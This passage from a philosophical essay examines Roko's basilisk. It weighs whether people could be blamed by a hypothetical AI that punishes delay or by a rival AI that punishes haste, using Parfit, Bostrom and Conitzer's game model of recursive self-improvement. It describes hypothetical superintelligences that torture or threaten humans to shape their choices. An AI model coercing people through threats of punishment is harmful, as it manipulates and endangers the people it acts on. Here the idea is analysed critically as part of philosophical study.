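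Parfit also warned against crediting people with an equal share of the total. In one of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform whose weight raises a lift. If the credit is divided equally, each rescuer has saved 25 lives. But suppose a fifth person is ready to replace anyone who leaves, and one of the four could save ten other people by going elsewhere. She should go, because the ten will die without her help and the miners will still be saved.

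The researcher may be in her position. If the researcher resigned, her company would probably hire someone else. If the replacement were 95 per cent as useful, her resignation would delay the AI in the illustration by about 26 minutes, or about 2,700 deaths at Roko's rate. Her share is much smaller because she is replaceable, but it isn't negligible. The engineer may be harder to replace, since nobody is waiting to give money in his place if he spends his on a boat.

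If Roko's other premises are true, neither the length of the chain nor the size of the share gives people alive now a good defence. But the calculation also depends on the assumption that an earlier AI is a better one.

### What would count as helping

In 2026 several people who build AI systems said that progress was too fast. In June Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced work and to check whether companies in different countries were complying. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view that one company stopping alone would only change who was ahead. In September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Amodei published his call to slow down the same month.

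ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reason Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave for withholding so much of METR's evidence. He wrote that explaining the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and it was speeding up while its chief executive called for slowing down. If these people are right about the danger, a benevolent AI might wish they had taken longer to build it.

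Roko's own way of counting supports this. He estimates that a year's delay would lose about 55 million lives, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. If a year of extra care reduced the probability that AI kills everyone by more than about one in 150, it would save more lives on average than the delay lost. This counts only people alive now. Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that a utilitarian who also counts future generations should care far more about whether humanity survives than about how soon it gets advanced technology. On his figures, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A utilitarian AI that agreed with him would have little interest in punishing people for a nine-hour delay, and might have more reason to punish those who had hurried.

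Experts have tried to find out which kind of help is best, but they disagree. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group that met in October to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. The members' suggestions ranged from better protection against hacking to a deep understanding of how to give advanced AI good aims. One was to ensure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining quite different outcomes.

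He also shows how much depends on a number nobody knows. In his simplest model, two players each decide whether to start the process. A player who starts it gains 1, and each start causes both players expected damage of *r*.

| *r* | Each player's result if both start | Each player's result if neither starts | What a selfish player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1/2 | 0 | Starts |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 0 | Starts |
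| 3/2 | −2 | 0 | Refrains |

In the top row, starting is good for everyone, so a researcher who speeds it up is helping. In the middle row, each player gains by starting whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the bottom row, starting harms even the player who does it. A researcher might do the same work in all three cases, and Conitzer thinks people do not yet understand the risks well enough to tell which case they are in.

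The result also changes if the dangers are not additive. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn it down as surely as two. A neighbour who is sure the other will light candles may as well light some too, though both would be better off if neither did. AI companies reason this way when they say a rival will build the technology anyway. The argument is valid only while each company expects the other to go ahead, and both have a strong reason to agree to stop.

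The donors of 2010 faced the same uncertainty. Many gave to Yudkowsky's institute so that the first superintelligence would be safe. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, partly by interesting others in it and by helping the AI company DeepMind find funding. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Altman was right, money given for safety may have hastened the race that the institute now wants to stop. Opinions differ about how much influence the institute had, but a donor in 2010 could hardly have predicted whether it would make AI safer or more dangerous.

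This is a much stronger defence for the engineer than the size of his share, but it has limits. Roko's rule covered existential risks in general, and some ways of reducing them, such as watching for new epidemics, look useful on almost any view. The engineer therefore has some idea of what helps, but he can still claim not to know whether giving away everything he can spare, rather than a tenth of it, would bring about the result the AI wanted. Even a well-informed judge could not tell him.

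The defence works less well for the researcher. Not knowing whether an act would help is a good excuse for not doing it, but a poor one for doing something that may be disastrous. If she has heard her own employers describe the danger and carries on, she resembles Alice with her spoon. She may answer that a careful person in her job is better than a careless one, or that she works on making the systems safer. Either could be true. If neither is, her defence is the weakest of the four, but the charge it fails to answer is that she helped to build the AI, which is the opposite of what Roko's AI would punish people for.

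### An AI that punishes the helpers

Some other AI might punish her for it. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an AI with the opposite aims was as reasonable to imagine as Roko's. Critics had long made the same objection to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should live as believers because the possible reward is infinite and what they give up is finite. There might, they replied, be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. According to RationalWiki, Roko accepted in 2020 that this reply also works against the basilisk.

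At least one person has reported a fear of this kind. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group called the Zizians, was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. In Roko's version, by contrast, a benevolent AI tortures the people who do not try hard enough.

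Let *p* be the probability that Roko's AI will exist and punish the engineer if he keeps his money, and *q* the probability that a rival will exist and punish him if he gives it away. Let *s* be the harm either punishment would do him, and *c* the harm of giving the money away. The threats give him enough reason to donate only if (*p* − *q*) × *s* is greater than *c*. If *p* and *q* are equal, the threats cancel out, however terrible the punishment is.

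RationalWiki says that people have no reason to think one such AI much more likely than another, and that neither is likely enough to consider. This doesn't quite settle the matter. If *s* is a billion times *c*, the engineer should donate whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in a billion, and nobody can show that the two probabilities are that close. There are also reasons to think they differ. People who want an AI as soon as possible might build one that rewards haste, while people who fear an accident might build one that punishes it. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and it means the engineer cannot assume that the possibilities cancel out.

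But a threat works only if people know what to do to avoid the punishment, and the engineer faces two threats that conflict. He can make himself safer from one AI only by exposing himself to the other, so he would have to know whether *p* or *q* was larger for the threats to influence his choice. The warnings of 2026 have made that harder to judge, because an AI that punishes recklessness is now at least as easy to imagine as one that punishes delay.

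Roko's AI could not be sure of its own safety either. RationalWiki suggests that the AI might be living in a simulation, run by a more powerful AI to see whether it would torture anyone. It could not rule this out, and by its own reasoning it would have to consider the possibility before punishing any donor.
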